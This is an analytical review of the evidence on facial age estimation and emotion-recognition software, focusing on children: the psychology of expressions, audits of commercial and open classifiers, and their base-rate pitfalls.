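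The critics are right that young asylum seekers in Britain are a hard group for the software. Many come from Afghanistan, Sudan and Vietnam, which belong to NIST's South Asian, East African and South East Asian groups. Some algorithms do far worse on these groups than on Eastern Europeans. The asylum seekers' pictures may also resemble NIST's border photographs more than its office portraits. The software is hard to test on them because a test needs true ages, which are unknown in these disputes.

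The government's strongest reply is that people make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is between an official alone and an official with the software. Whether the software would help depends mostly on where the Home Office sets the limit. If an estimate of 18 or more counts as evidence of adulthood, then on the bell-curve assumptions above, the software would take 35% of people who have just turned 17 for adults. If the limit is 25, the best algorithms rarely mistake a child for an adult. Regula's algorithm estimated that 2.4% of 17-year-olds were 25 or older, averaged over both sexes and all six regions. But it put only 12% of 20-year-olds over that limit, so it would provide no evidence of adulthood for the other 88%. The software is least useful for people in their late teens or early twenties, who are most of those whose age officials dispute.

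## Does a child's facial expression show what the child feels?

A child's facial expression is only loosely related to what the child feels. On average, people who feel happy, sad, angry, disgusted, afraid or surprised make the face that textbooks pair with that emotion less than a quarter of the time, and researchers who filmed children in emotional situations also found a weak link between expression and feeling. Researchers can check an age estimate against a birth date, but they have no such record of a feeling. They must ask the child, guess from the situation or have someone judge the child's behaviour, and each of these methods can go wrong.

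Suppose a home video shows a six-year-old girl with raised eyebrows and an open mouth, and a service gives the frame a surprise score of 80. Raising her eyebrows and opening her mouth are facial movements. Most viewers would say she looks surprised, which is a perceived emotion. She may have felt surprise or delight, or she may have felt little and been about to bite into a sandwich. The score predicts the perceived emotion, because the network learned from viewers' labels, but people can easily mistake it for a measure of the movement or the feeling.

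To conclude from the 80 that she was surprised, a researcher has to assume that:

- the software read the movements of her face correctly
- people who look at such a face agree that it shows surprise
- children make that face when they are surprised and seldom make it otherwise

### Reading the movement

Psychologists describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It gives each visible movement, or action unit, a number. AU1 raises the inner eyebrows, AU2 raises the outer eyebrows, and AU26 drops the jaw. Coders record these movements without interpreting them as emotions.

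In good conditions, software is good at detecting action units, the individual facial movements that make up expressions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on faces and feelings, reports that software agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed pictures. In a 2017 contest on everyday pictures, accuracy fell below 83%, and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was under 0.65. F1 is more informative here because most action units are absent from most pictures, which inflates accuracy.

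Software has probably improved since then. But Face++ and Amazon Rekognition return emotion words rather than action units, so a researcher can't tell whether a high surprise score came from the eyebrows, the jaw or something else in the image.

### Agreement among observers

In most experiments on how people read faces, viewers see a photograph and a short list of emotion words. Barrett and colleagues argue that the list inflates agreement, because a viewer who must choose among six emotions cannot answer "confused". When experimenters offered stories about determination or puzzlement instead of anger, people matched scowling faces to those stories. Agreement is lower when viewers choose their own words.

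How people interpret facial expressions also varies between cultures. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western viewers call fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, likewise found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces.

Observers also use the situation to judge emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, viewers rated photographs of actors with and without the scenario each actor was portraying, and their judgements of the emotion changed with the context. A face-analysis service processes only the cropped face, so its estimate cannot take into account, for example, a dog that has just run at the child.

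Khan, Crenn and colleagues (2018), in *A novel database of children's spontaneous facial expressions (LIRIS-CSE)*, filmed 12 children aged 6 to 12 as they watched cartoons and funny or frightening clips. Twenty-two adults labelled the children's expressions, and their labels matched the emotion the clip was meant to induce 55.3% of the time overall, 73.2% for happiness and 40.1% for fear, which they often confused with surprise and disgust. These figures probably overstate the observers' accuracy, because Khan and colleagues had cut the recordings so that each showed one pronounced expression. But some of the mismatches may not be the observers' mistakes, since a cartoon monster meant to frighten a child may have amused the child instead.

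### The basic-emotion view and its critics

The basic-emotion view, developed mainly by Ekman, is the strongest case for reading feelings from faces. It holds that humans evolved a small set of emotions, each with its own function, bodily changes and typical facial expression. Most theorists who hold this view include at least happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust, according to van Heijst and co-authors (2023). Early support came from studies in which people from different cultures recognised the same expressions. In this view, fear raises the eyebrows and upper eyelids (AU1, AU2 and AU5), while happiness lifts the cheeks and the corners of the lips (AU6 and AU12).

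The view allows for variation, since people can suppress an expression and follow display rules, which are learned norms about which feelings to show. But it treats the typical face as the core signal. The view has clearly influenced software, as the seven Face++ labels are Ekman's six classic emotions plus "neutral". Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) note in *The emotion–facial expression link* that the developers of several automatic tools assumed that expressions match feelings, although researchers still dispute this.

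Barrett and colleagues argue that emotions don't each have a core facial signal. An angry person, they say, may scowl, smile or go blank, depending on the situation and the person's goals, and people also scowl when concentrating. To reveal a feeling, an expression would need high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate, as a good software label does.

An analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, cited by Barrett and colleagues, found that people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found the complete predicted face in only 13% of episodes, and either the complete or a partial version in 23%. The correlation between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30.

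Few studies report the false-positive rate, though it strongly affects how often software would be right about what a child feels. Suppose a child is afraid in 10% of frames, makes the fear face in 22% of those and makes it in 3% of the others. Even software that detected the face perfectly would be right about fear in only 45% of the frames it flagged. If the child made the face in 10% of the other frames instead of 3%, that figure would fall to 20%.

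A researcher can learn almost nothing from the absence of a fear face, whatever the false-positive rate. In the first case, the child would still be afraid in 8% of the frames without a fear face, compared with 10% of all frames. A low average fear score is therefore very weak evidence that a child was calm.

### Evidence for a closer link

Defenders of the basic-emotion view interpret the same numbers differently. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on Durán and Fernández-Dols, points out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies that compare the same person at different moments, and left studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness. It argues that including these studies would make the association look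 stronger.

Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings influence faces. But at that correlation, the face accounts for 9% of the variation in reported feeling, and using the face to predict how strongly someone feels reduces the typical error by about 5%.

Measurement error also weakens the observed correlation. If the reports of feeling and the coding of faces each had a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means no random error, the correlation between actual feelings and expressions would be 0.43. Expressions would still explain less than a fifth of the variation in feelings.

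The most impressive evidence of a regular link between expression and feeling comes from averages across many people. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of adults reacting to 2,185 short videos. For each video, they used viewers' average expression to predict viewers' average reported feeling, and the predictions correlated with the reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. The researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively, and some of the researchers work at Google or Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software.

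Cowen and colleagues averaged over different people who watched the same video, which cancels out much of what is peculiar to each person. Averaging 600 frames of one child doesn't do this, so a boy who rarely shows fear on his face will have a low fear score however many frames the researcher collects.

Expressions are also fairly consistent across cultures. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review that covers 15 studies of spontaneous expressions, seven of them with children, reports high consistency for happiness, sadness and fear. Intensity and frequency varied, and East Asian participants in particular tended to tone their expressions down. This consistency doesn't show that a face reveals a feeling in any one case, and because intensity varies, a lower score may come from restraint rather than weaker feeling.

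### How expressions develop

In babies, some textbook expressions have little to do with emotion. Opening the mouth also raises a newborn's eyebrows, so a newborn can look surprised for purely muscular reasons. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers held one-year-olds' arms to make them angry. Only 24% made the anger face, while 54% made the surprise face. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the fear face and 37% made the joy face.

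The psychologist Linda Camras and colleagues compared fear and anger in 11-month-olds from the United States, China and Japan. They showed the babies a growling toy gorilla head or restrained their arms. Observers judged the babies to be fearful or angry from their body movements, but the babies' faces moved the same way in both situations.

Adult-like expressions appear after the first year, and even then they are only loosely linked to particular emotions. One team filmed families at home for four days and picked out situations likely to make a child angry, such as quarrels with siblings and refusals by parents. The children scowled in 16.2% of these situations. They more often raised their voices (42%) or whined (about 21%), which still frames don't capture. Children may whine more than they scowl because whining is harder for a parent to ignore.

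Camras, Vanessa Castro, Amy Halberstadt and Michael Shuster later filmed children aged 7 to 9 in a laboratory as the children discussed a conflict with their mothers, such as one over chores or bedtime. Again, the expected facial expressions were not common in the situations that called for them, and they also appeared in other situations.

Researchers can't ethically terrify children, so evidence on strong fear is scarce. One source is the "Scary Maze" prank, in which a frightening face suddenly fills the screen during an online game. *Faces in the wild* (2020) analysed 60 YouTube videos of children aged 4 to 7 who fell for it. Undergraduates rated the children's emotions from their non-facial behaviour, so the faces did not influence the ratings. They rated fear and surprise highest, and the children's faces showed these two expressions more than any others. This supports the basic-emotion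 view, but fewer than half of the children made the complete textbook expression, even though parents probably posted the most dramatic reactions.

Conversely, *Spontaneously Produced Facial Expressions in Infants and Children*, a chapter that brings together several of these studies, concludes that young people sometimes make textbook expressions when they are unlikely to be feeling the matching emotion.

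### Fear in the body

Children may also express an emotion with the body. In *Fusing Body Posture with Facial Expressions for Joint Recognition of Affect*, Filntisis, Efthymiou and colleagues (2019) asked 30 children aged 6 to 12 to act out six emotions, first for an adult and then in a game with robots. The children got no guidance on how to express the emotions. Three annotators then recorded whether the child in each clip used the face, the body or both.

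| Emotion acted | Clips in which the child used the face | Clips in which the child used the body |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% | 20% |
| Surprise | 100% | 43% |
| Disgust | 98% | 42% |
| Sadness | 86% | 49% |
| Anger | 85% | 70% |
| Fear | 42% | 98% |

Children acting afraid typically crossed their arms and glanced around quickly, with only weak facial expressions. A service that analyses only the face could detect happiness in every clip but fear in fewer than half. If a researcher found far more happiness than fear in such footage, part of the difference would arise because the children showed fear less in their faces.

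The percentages describe clips rather than children, and only 215 of the 360 recordings were usable, partly because some children were too shy to act. That leaves about 36 clips per emotion. The annotators also agreed much less about faces than about bodies (0.48 against 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), because some facial expressions were very slight. The children were acting, so the study shows how they think fear looks, which may differ from how they behave when they are afraid.

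### The uneasy child who smiles

By about age three, North American children know that people can fake or hide feelings, and they do it themselves. In an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole, which Barrett and colleagues recount, preschoolers expected a reward and unwrapped something disappointing, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. They smiled and said thank you in front of the smiling adult who had given it to them. Many also looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the gift.

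The children's polite smiles included raised cheeks, which many psychologists have treated as the mark of genuine happiness. Raised cheeks therefore won't distinguish a polite smile from a happy one. The children's posture and words were better clues, but a face-analysis service doesn't process them. If the service's scores must add up to a fixed total, a high happiness score for a polite smile also lowers the scores for sadness and fear, making the frame look even more reassuring.

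Children don't need to see other people's faces to learn to hide disappointment. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review of research on blind people, describes a similar test with 12 blind and 12 sighted children aged 6 to 13. Both groups hid their disappointment behind a smile. When interviewers asked about it afterwards, seven of the sighted children mentioned controlling their faces, compared with one of the blind children.

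### The child who performs for the camera

People change their facial expressions when they have an audience. Olympic medallists smiled when they faced the crowd on the podium but not while they waited behind the podium, though they were presumably just as happy. Among winning judo fighters, interaction with an audience predicted cheek-raising smiles better than reported happiness did. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study made such a smile, all of them during a social interaction. These were athletes, and there seem to be no direct studies of how a camera changes children's expressions, but a child who films toy reviews for thousands of viewers is probably affected at least as much.

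When a child is performing, the software may read the expression correctly and still mislead a researcher about what the child feels. If a boy gasps theatrically at a toy he unwrapped the day before, a high surprise score describes his face correctly even though he is not surprised. Posed expressions also resemble the textbook faces more closely than spontaneous ones do, so they may produce some of a service's highest-confidence scores.

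A camera can also make people more reserved. Cowen and colleagues added their instruction to be expressive after some participants in a pilot said they had suppressed their reactions. So researchers can't assume that filming always makes faces more expressive, or correct for its effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

### What a score can still measure

Barrett and colleagues write that emotion-reading technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions". But the scores do estimate how a face looks to viewers, which is a legitimate thing to study. A researcher might ask whether the most-watched family videos show more surprised-looking children, or whether children smile more when an adult is in the frame. Neither question depends on what the children felt, and even an insincere smile affects the people who see it.

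Scores may also support cautious conclusions about shared reactions. If 50 children watch the same scene and their faces become more fearful at the same moment, the scene probably affected them. Comparing each child with their own earlier frames removes some of the difference between expressive and reserved children. This is still an inference from adult data, since Cowen and colleagues did not study children.

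Broad categories of emotion are safer to use than narrow ones. Barrett and colleagues find little evidence that young children's faces signal specific emotions, but they accept that babies' faces, together with their voices and movements, reliably convey distress and arousal. A researcher could therefore combine the scores for anger, fear, sadness and disgust into a single measure of how unpleasant an expression looks. This avoids having to tell fear from disgust, although a disappointed child's polite smile would still count as pleasant.

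## How well do commercial services label children's expressions in photographs?

Expression scores are often wrong for children, even when treated only as descriptions of how a face looks. The main test of commercial services on photographs of minors dates from 2018. Averaged across six emotions, the better services recognised about 60% of the expressions, while adult viewers recognised more than 80%, though that figure somewhat overstates how well people do. The services recognised nearly every happy face but missed most of the frightened ones. The companies have since replaced or withdrawn many of their models, so the results are now historical, but the arithmetic behind them still applies to any service that sorts faces into emotions.

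### The photographs

Testing how well a service labels expressions requires photographs with known correct labels. Psychologists produce these by asking people to show a particular emotion and then checking whether viewers can name it. Most such photographs show adults, but by 2015 researchers had published at least five sets that include minors.

*The NIMH Child Emotional Faces Picture Set (NIMH-ChEFS)* (Egger, Pine and colleagues, 2011) describes photographs that the US National Institute of Mental Health took of 59 students of a children's theatre near Washington. A theatre coach told each student which expression to pose, the photographer took five to ten pictures of each expression, and the researchers kept the best one. Twenty staff members at Duke University then chose a label for every picture from a list of five, and 90% of their choices matched the intended expression.

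Untrained children's expressions are harder to read. For *The Dartmouth Database of Children's Faces*, Dalrymple, Gomez and Duchaine (2013) asked children to imagine situations, such as sitting in chewing gum for disgust. Viewers named 79.7% of the expressions correctly but only 49% of the fearful ones, even after the team had dropped the 21 children whose faces were hardest to read. *The Child Affective Facial Expression (CAFE) set* (LoBue and Thrasher, 2015) describes the set with the youngest children. A photographer made each face for the child to copy, with prompts such as "show me those teeth!" A hundred students labelled the 1,192 pictures correctly 66% of the time overall and 42% of the time for fear.

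The Brazilian set is the only one of the five with spontaneous expressions. Romani-Sponchiado, Sanvicente-Vieira and colleagues (2015), in *Child Emotions Picture Set (CEPS)*, filmed children as they watched a scene from the horror film *Paranormal Activity* or a silent optical illusion that ended in a scream. The children then said what they had felt, and the team discarded pictures that did not match the intended emotion. The team also asked the children to pose the same expressions. The fifth set, from Radboud University in the Netherlands, mostly shows adults but includes ten Dutch children, according to an overview by Prada, Garrido and colleagues (2018), in *Subjective ratings and emotional recognition of children's facial expressions*.

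The testers left out photographs that too many viewers had misread. The last two columns show the share of viewers' labels that were correct for the remaining photographs.

| Set | Minors | Ethnicity | Expressions | Photographs kept | Viewers correct, fear | Viewers correct, happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIMH-ChEFS | 59, aged 10–17 | about 54 white, by appearance | posed by drama students | 482 of 534 | 96% | 99% |
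| Dartmouth | 80, aged 6–16 | all white | posed | 910 of 1,280 | 82% | 96% |
| Radboud | 10, aged 8–12 | all white | posed | 183 of 240 | 86% | 97% |
| CEPS | 17, aged 6–11 | mostly white | 135 posed, 90 spontaneous | 225 of 273 | 74% | 96% |
| CAFE | 154, aged 2–8 | 77 white, 27 African American, 23 Latino, 16 Asian, 11 South Asian | posed by copying | 789 of 1,192 | 70% | 89% |

Together the sets contain 2,589 photographs, and 90 of them show a spontaneous expression. Nearly all the rest are deliberate poses by children facing a camera in good light, which are among the easiest photographs of children to label.

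### Eight services in 2018

In *A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems*, Bryant and Howard (2019) ran the five sets through eight services between May and July 2018: Affectiva, Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Google Cloud Vision, Kairos, Microsoft, Sighthound and Skybiometry. For each photograph, they compared the service's highest-scoring emotion with the label in the set. They did not score Google on fear or disgust, or Amazon on fear, because those services lacked those labels at the time.

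Google had the highest average sensitivity, partly because it did not label fear, which was one of the two emotions, along with sadness, that the other services recognized least well. Sighthound came next with 62%, closely followed by Face++, Microsoft (59%) and Skybiometry. Every service except Kairos did best on happiness and surprise. No service reached 80% on more than two of the six emotions, while viewers averaged at least 82% on every one.

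Affectiva, whose makers reported accuracy in the high nineties for key emotions, had an average sensitivity of 49%. It found no face in 15% of the photographs, while Kairos missed 9%, Skybiometry missed 2%, and the other five missed less than 1%. Bryant and Howard define sensitivity as a share of all the images with a given label, so the missed faces presumably count as errors. If they do, and if Affectiva missed faces equally often for every expression, it correctly labelled about 58% of the faces it found. Part of its low score would then come from failing to find children's faces, which matters to a researcher because a missing row in a table is much easier to notice than a wrong emotion.

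### The human benchmark

The comparison gives people an advantage over the software, because Bryant and Howard kept a photograph only if most viewers had given it the intended label. The cut-off was at least 75% of viewers for three of the sets and 60% for CEPS. (For CAFE they report a cut-off of 66%, but their 789 photographs match the subset that LoBue and Thrasher selected at 60%.) They then used the same viewers' labels for the remaining photographs as the human score. This selection removed photographs that people often misread, but kept those that people could read and the software could not.

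In CAFE, this filter raises human viewers' accuracy from 66% to 81% overall and from 42% to 70% for fear. In the Dartmouth set, it raises their accuracy for fear from 49% to 82%.

Some of that rise could be luck, since a cut-off also favours pictures that happened to get generous ratings. LoBue and Thrasher's students labelled everything again a week later. On the selected photographs they were right 79% of the time, compared with 81% the first time, so luck explains very little of the rise. It may explain more in CEPS, where only five psychologists rated each picture.

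The true gap between people and software is therefore probably smaller than the published one, but its size is unknown because Bryant and Howard did not run the services on the discarded pictures. Fear is the exception, at least for Microsoft. Students recognised 42% of CAFE's fearful faces before filtering, while Microsoft's service recognised 16.5% of the fearful faces that remained across all five sets after filtering.

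### Microsoft's service and the frightened face

Howard had already tested Microsoft's service on four of the sets during a research visit to the company. Howard, Zhang and Horvitz (2017), in *Addressing Bias in Machine Learning Algorithms*, report its sensitivity for each expression:

| Expression | NIMH-ChEFS | Dartmouth | Radboud | CEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
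| Neutral | 100% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Surprise | none in set | 91% | 100% | 81% |
| Sadness | 48% | 64% | 95% | 52% |
| Disgust | none in set | 55% | 100% | 10% |
| Anger | 43% | 35% | 54% | 50% |
| Fear | 13% | 25% | 33% | 5% |
| All photographs | 62% | 81% | 83% | 61% |

The service did worst overall on CEPS, which is the set closest to everyday pictures because it contains spontaneous and deliberately mild expressions. Every set except the drama students' had only 20 or 21 fearful photographs, so the 5% figure for fear in CEPS represents one face and the 33% in Radboud represents seven.

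By Howard and colleagues' counts, the service labelled 107 of 162 fearful faces "surprise", about two-thirds. The two expressions share most of their movements. In the standard descriptions, a surprised face has raised inner and outer eyebrows (AU1 and AU2), raised upper eyelids (AU5) and parted lips or a dropped jaw (AU25 or AU26). A fearful face has all of these, plus lowered brows (AU4), tightened eyelids (AU7) and lips stretched sideways (AU20). If a child leaves out the last three, or makes them too faintly for the network to detect, the remaining movements match the standard description of surprise. People make the same mistake, and Dartmouth's viewers chose "surprise" for 26% of the fearful faces.

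The service recognised about 167 of the 184 surprised faces in these sets, or 91%. But it also labelled at least 107 frightened children as surprised, so no more than 61% of its "surprise" labels were correct.

Howard and colleagues tried to correct this error without access to Microsoft's network. Whenever the service labelled a face "surprise", they measured seven proportions of the face, such as the height of the open mouth and of the left eye, and passed them to a small program trained to distinguish fear from surprise. A second program checked each face that the first had moved to "fear". They trained both programs on half of the relevant photographs from three of the sets. They kept CEPS out of the training, which makes it the fairest test. On CEPS, sensitivity for fear rose from 5% to 55%, and sensitivity for surprise stayed at 81%.

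In the Dartmouth set, the repair recognized nine more fearful faces, for a total of 14 out of 20, but about ten fewer surprised ones, most or all of which must have been relabeled as fear. At best, 14 of about 24 fear labels were correct. The reported gain of 17.3% in the "overall recognition rate" appears to leave out every expression except fear and surprise. On CEPS the repair corrected ten faces, which is 19.6% of the set's 51 fearful and surprised photographs, matching the published figure, but 4.4% of all 225 photographs.

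### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Microsoft's service did about equally well in the 2017 and 2018 tests. It was right on about 73% of all the photographs in the 2017 test and averaged 59% in the 2018 test, but the two figures were calculated differently. The 2017 figure counts every photograph once, and 44% of the photographs were happy or neutral, the two expressions the service almost never missed. For the 2018 figure, Bryant and Howard averaged the sensitivities for six emotions, so fear counted as much as happiness and neutral faces did not count. Averaging the 2017 results the same way gives about 60%.

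In the 2018 test, Microsoft's sensitivity for fear was 16.5% and its positive predictive value was 100%. The five sets contain 188 fearful photographs in total, so the service must have labelled 31 faces "fear", all correctly, and missed the other 157 fearful faces.

The service correctly identified 31 fearful faces and labeled none of the 2,401 other faces as fearful, so it was right about 94% of the photographs. That is only slightly better than the 93% a program would score by never labeling any face as fearful.

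The service's usefulness depends on what a researcher needs. A psychologist looking for a few clear examples of frightened faces could have trusted its labels. One measuring how often the children in a collection looked afraid would have counted about one frightened face for every six in the photographs. Anyone comparing two groups of children would also have had to assume that the service missed the same share of frightened faces in both.

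The 100% positive predictive value comes from only 31 labels, all correct, which is compatible with a true value as low as about 91%. Of the 188 fearful faces, 102 came from the drama students, whose average age was 13.6. Only 25 came from CAFE's two- to eight-year-olds, because another 115 CAFE faces were left out when viewers could not agree on them. The result for fear therefore applies mostly to teenagers and older children with acting lessons.

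Bryant and Howard suggest that services differ in how much evidence they require before giving a label. A strict service gives few labels and is usually right, while a lenient one finds more of the frightened faces but raises more false alarms. The companies set this threshold, and customers can't see it from the top label alone.

### When fear is rare

Imagine a more lenient service that finds half of all fearful faces and wrongly labels 4% of the others as fearful. With a sensitivity of 50%, it looks three times as good as Microsoft's. The formula for positive predictive value given earlier shows what its fear labels are worth in collections of 1,000 faces:

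| Share of faces that show fear | Correct fear labels | Wrong fear labels | Share of fear labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 32 | 76% |
| 7% | 35 | 37 | 48% |
| 2% | 10 | 39 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 40 | 6% |

The service performs equally well in every row. Its fear labels are less often correct when fewer faces show fear, because the number of other faces it can mistake for frightened ones hardly changes. For 76% of its fear labels to be correct when 2% of faces show fear, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, less than a tenth of its actual rate.

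The realistic rows are in the bottom half of the table. The second row is close to the share of fear in Bryant and Howard's photographs. Fear typically makes up about 15% of the pictures in the adult laboratory sets that Suresh and colleagues used, where actors and volunteers worked through a list of emotions. It makes up 2.3% of RAF-DB (photographs from Flickr), 2.2% of AffectNet (images from search engines) and 1.9% of Suresh and colleagues' frames from YouTube reaction videos. Some other web collections contain more, but their makers searched for emotional words, as did the makers of RAF-DB and AffectNet. Fear may well be rarer than 2% in family photographs or a classroom, where nobody has searched for emotion.

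A strict service's labels are much more reliable when an expression is rare. Microsoft's service made no false fear labels among 2,401 faces, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.12%. At that rate, and with its sensitivity of 16.5%, about 73% of its fear labels would still be correct if 2% of faces showed fear. This assumes the service is as accurate on ordinary pictures as on studio portraits, which is doubtful. Still, the service with the lower sensitivity could be the better choice for finding examples of a rare expression.

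A published positive predictive value therefore applies only to collections with a similar mix of expressions. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over better to other collections, but they also change when the pictures are harder to label.

### Are the errors due to age?

The comparisons with adults are weak evidence that the software fails on children because it was trained on adults' faces, although the 2018 results are often read that way. The explanation is still plausible. Washington, Kalantarian and colleagues (2022), who study software for children with autism and similar conditions, also report that most emotion classifiers are trained on adults' faces and do worse on children's.

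Bryant and Howard take their adult figures from an earlier study, in which average sensitivity was 76% for Sighthound and 61% for Microsoft. Sensitivity on children was 14 points lower for Sighthound and 2 points lower for Microsoft. Howard and colleagues also compare Microsoft's results on the four sets of minors, which ranged from 61% to 83%, with a figure of about 88% for adults from another study. In both cases the adults and the children appeared in different photographs, so the gap could come from the lighting, the acting, the choice of pictures or the age of the faces.

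Differences between sets of photographs can easily produce gaps this large. When Suresh and colleagues trained a network on one set and tested it on the others, its average accuracy was 42%, compared with 76% when the training and test pictures came from the same set. On twelve sets, none of them devoted to children, Rekognition was on average 30 percentage points less accurate than a network trained on pictures from the same set, and Face++ was 25 points less accurate. Microsoft's service was 17 points less accurate on the seven sets for which they had its results.

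Somewhat better evidence comes from a program that Khan, Meyer and Bouakaz trained in 2015 on the Dartmouth children alone. Howard and colleagues report that it recognised 68% of the expressions in NIMH-ChEFS, which was not part of its training data, while Microsoft's far larger network recognised 62%. This suggests that training on children helps, but both sets consist of posed studio portraits, so the program may have benefited as much from training on similar poses as from training on similar ages.

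The Radboud set would allow a cleaner comparison between children and adults, because its photographs of ten children and 39 adults were taken in a standardised format, with the same camera and instructions. Neither team reported results for the adults. Ten children from one country would still be a small sample.

### Tests since 2022

We found no test from 2023 to 2026 of a commercial service on photographs of children, though one may exist. Bryant and Howard went on to study adults. *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, which they wrote with Kim and one other colleague, compares young, middle-aged and older people. *Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis* compares the commercial platform iMotions with an open program, but it uses video of 53 students, which raises different problems.

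There is no current figure for how well Rekognition, Face++ or Google's service labels children's expressions in photographs. The old figures are a poor substitute because Bryant and Howard's results predate Amazon's fear label, and Microsoft's service, whose errors are best documented, is no longer available. The newer models may be much better, but no published evidence shows this.

Better material for a new test is now available. *The Qingdao Preschooler Facial Expression Set* (Chen, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) presents 712 photographs of 54 Chinese preschoolers, which would add to the five older sets, all from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. *Capturing variability in children's faces* (Thierry, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers 500 artificial faces that look like children aged 3 to 10 from 15 racial or ethnic groups. No real child posed for these faces, so the services'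 labels can only be checked against adult viewers' judgments, but the services also learn to predict such judgments.

Repeating the 2018 test on all 2,589 photographs would take about an hour and a half per service at the pace of Küntzler's script.

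## Which children's expressions are misread, and why?

Expression software most clearly misreads children whose mouths are open. It often labels them surprised, whatever their expression, and it also labels many frightened children surprised. The evidence on race is thinner. One audit found the lowest accuracy for South Asian children, but it included only ten of them. In 2018, two commercial services rated Black men as angrier or more contemptuous than White men, and there seems to be no published test of whether they did the same to Black children. Much of the error probably comes from the classifier head, the last layer of the network, which learns from labels that people gave mostly to adult faces.

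### Five open models and four sets of photographs

The most detailed evidence is in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026), an audit that appeared in October. It tested five openly available models (EmoNet, EmotiEffLib, DDAMFN++, OpenFace 3.0 and LibreFace) and no commercial products. All five learned expressions from AffectNet, a collection of web images that mostly shows adults. Hallmen and colleagues found no set of children's faces in any model's documented training data.

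The team ran the models on 1,963 photographs: 1,192 from CAFE, a set of two- to eight-year-olds, 533 from the NIMH set of drama students, 80 of children from the Radboud set and 158 from a newer set called ChildEFES. They cropped the faces to the format each model was built for, converted every output to one of the same eight expression labels and scored all the models in the same way.

On Radboud's studio portraits, four of the five models were right at least 89% of the time, and LibreFace was right 66% of the time. On CAFE, the range was 49% to 64%. Hallmen and colleagues call this a "child gap", which is too strong a name for it. On AffectNet's own test pictures the same models scored 44% to 68%, and every one of them did better on Radboud's children than on those mostly adult faces. Untrained adult viewers labelled only 66% of CAFE's photographs correctly. The totals mainly reflect how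 hard each set is, and Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not isolate the effect of age. (On children's spontaneous video, the models did barely better than guessing, for reasons that have much to do with video.)

Comparisons within CAFE are more useful, because all its children posed for the same photographer against the same background.

### Open mouths

CAFE's photographer asked the children to make most expressions twice, once with the mouth closed and once with it open. Hallmen and colleagues report that the five models averaged 69% accuracy on closed-mouth faces and 46% on open-mouth faces. When the models misread an open-mouth face, they labeled it "surprise" 65% of the time. Depending on the model, 6% to 14% of closed-mouth faces were wrongly labeled "surprise", compared with 22% to 51% of open-mouth faces.

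A dropped jaw (AU26) is the main suspected reason that models misread children's expressions as surprise. Hallmen and colleagues used LibreFace to estimate how far the jaw had dropped in each photograph and sorted the photographs into thirds. On average, 7% of the models answered "surprise" in the lowest third, 21% in the middle third and 51% in the highest. The correlation between estimated jaw drop and the answer "surprise" was 0.50, against 0.21 for parted lips (AU25), and OpenFace's estimates gave similar figures. No human coder checked either program's estimates. The calculation also seems to include the children who were posing surprise, for whom "surprise" is the right answer and a dropped jaw is part of the pose, so part of the correlation would come from correct answers.

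The audit appears to have counted CAFE's 103 surprised faces in the wrong group when it calculated the 46% and 69% figures. Hallmen and colleagues write that the children posed surprise only with a closed mouth, but LoBue and Thrasher, who made the set, report that they posed it only with an open mouth. The five models averaged 59.5% on the whole set. The 46% and 69% figures combine to 59.7% if the surprised faces are in the closed-mouth group, but to only 57.7% if they are in the open-mouth group. A likely cause of the error is that CAFE's own tables mark every open-mouth expression except surprise with the word "open".

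The mistake exaggerates the gap because these models recognise surprise easily. If they recognised 85% of the surprised faces, moving those faces to the right group would change the figures to about 53% for open mouths and 66% for closed ones. Hallmen and colleagues also calculated a class-adjusted gap in each model's accuracy, which leaves out surprise and gives equal weight to the six expressions that children posed with both open and closed mouths. This gap was 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

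That is still large, but people have trouble with the same photographs. LoBue and Thrasher give the share of viewers' labels that were correct:

| Expression posed | Mouth closed | Mouth open |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 93% | 74% |
| Neutral | 86% | 40% |
| Sadness | 75% | 45% |
| Anger | 66% | 66% |
| Fear | 45% | 38% |
| Disgust | 54% | 73% |
| Average of the six | 70% | 56% |

Adult viewers are about 14 points less accurate on open-mouth expressions, a drop within the range found for the models. Disgust is the exception, probably because its open-mouth version included a stuck-out tongue.

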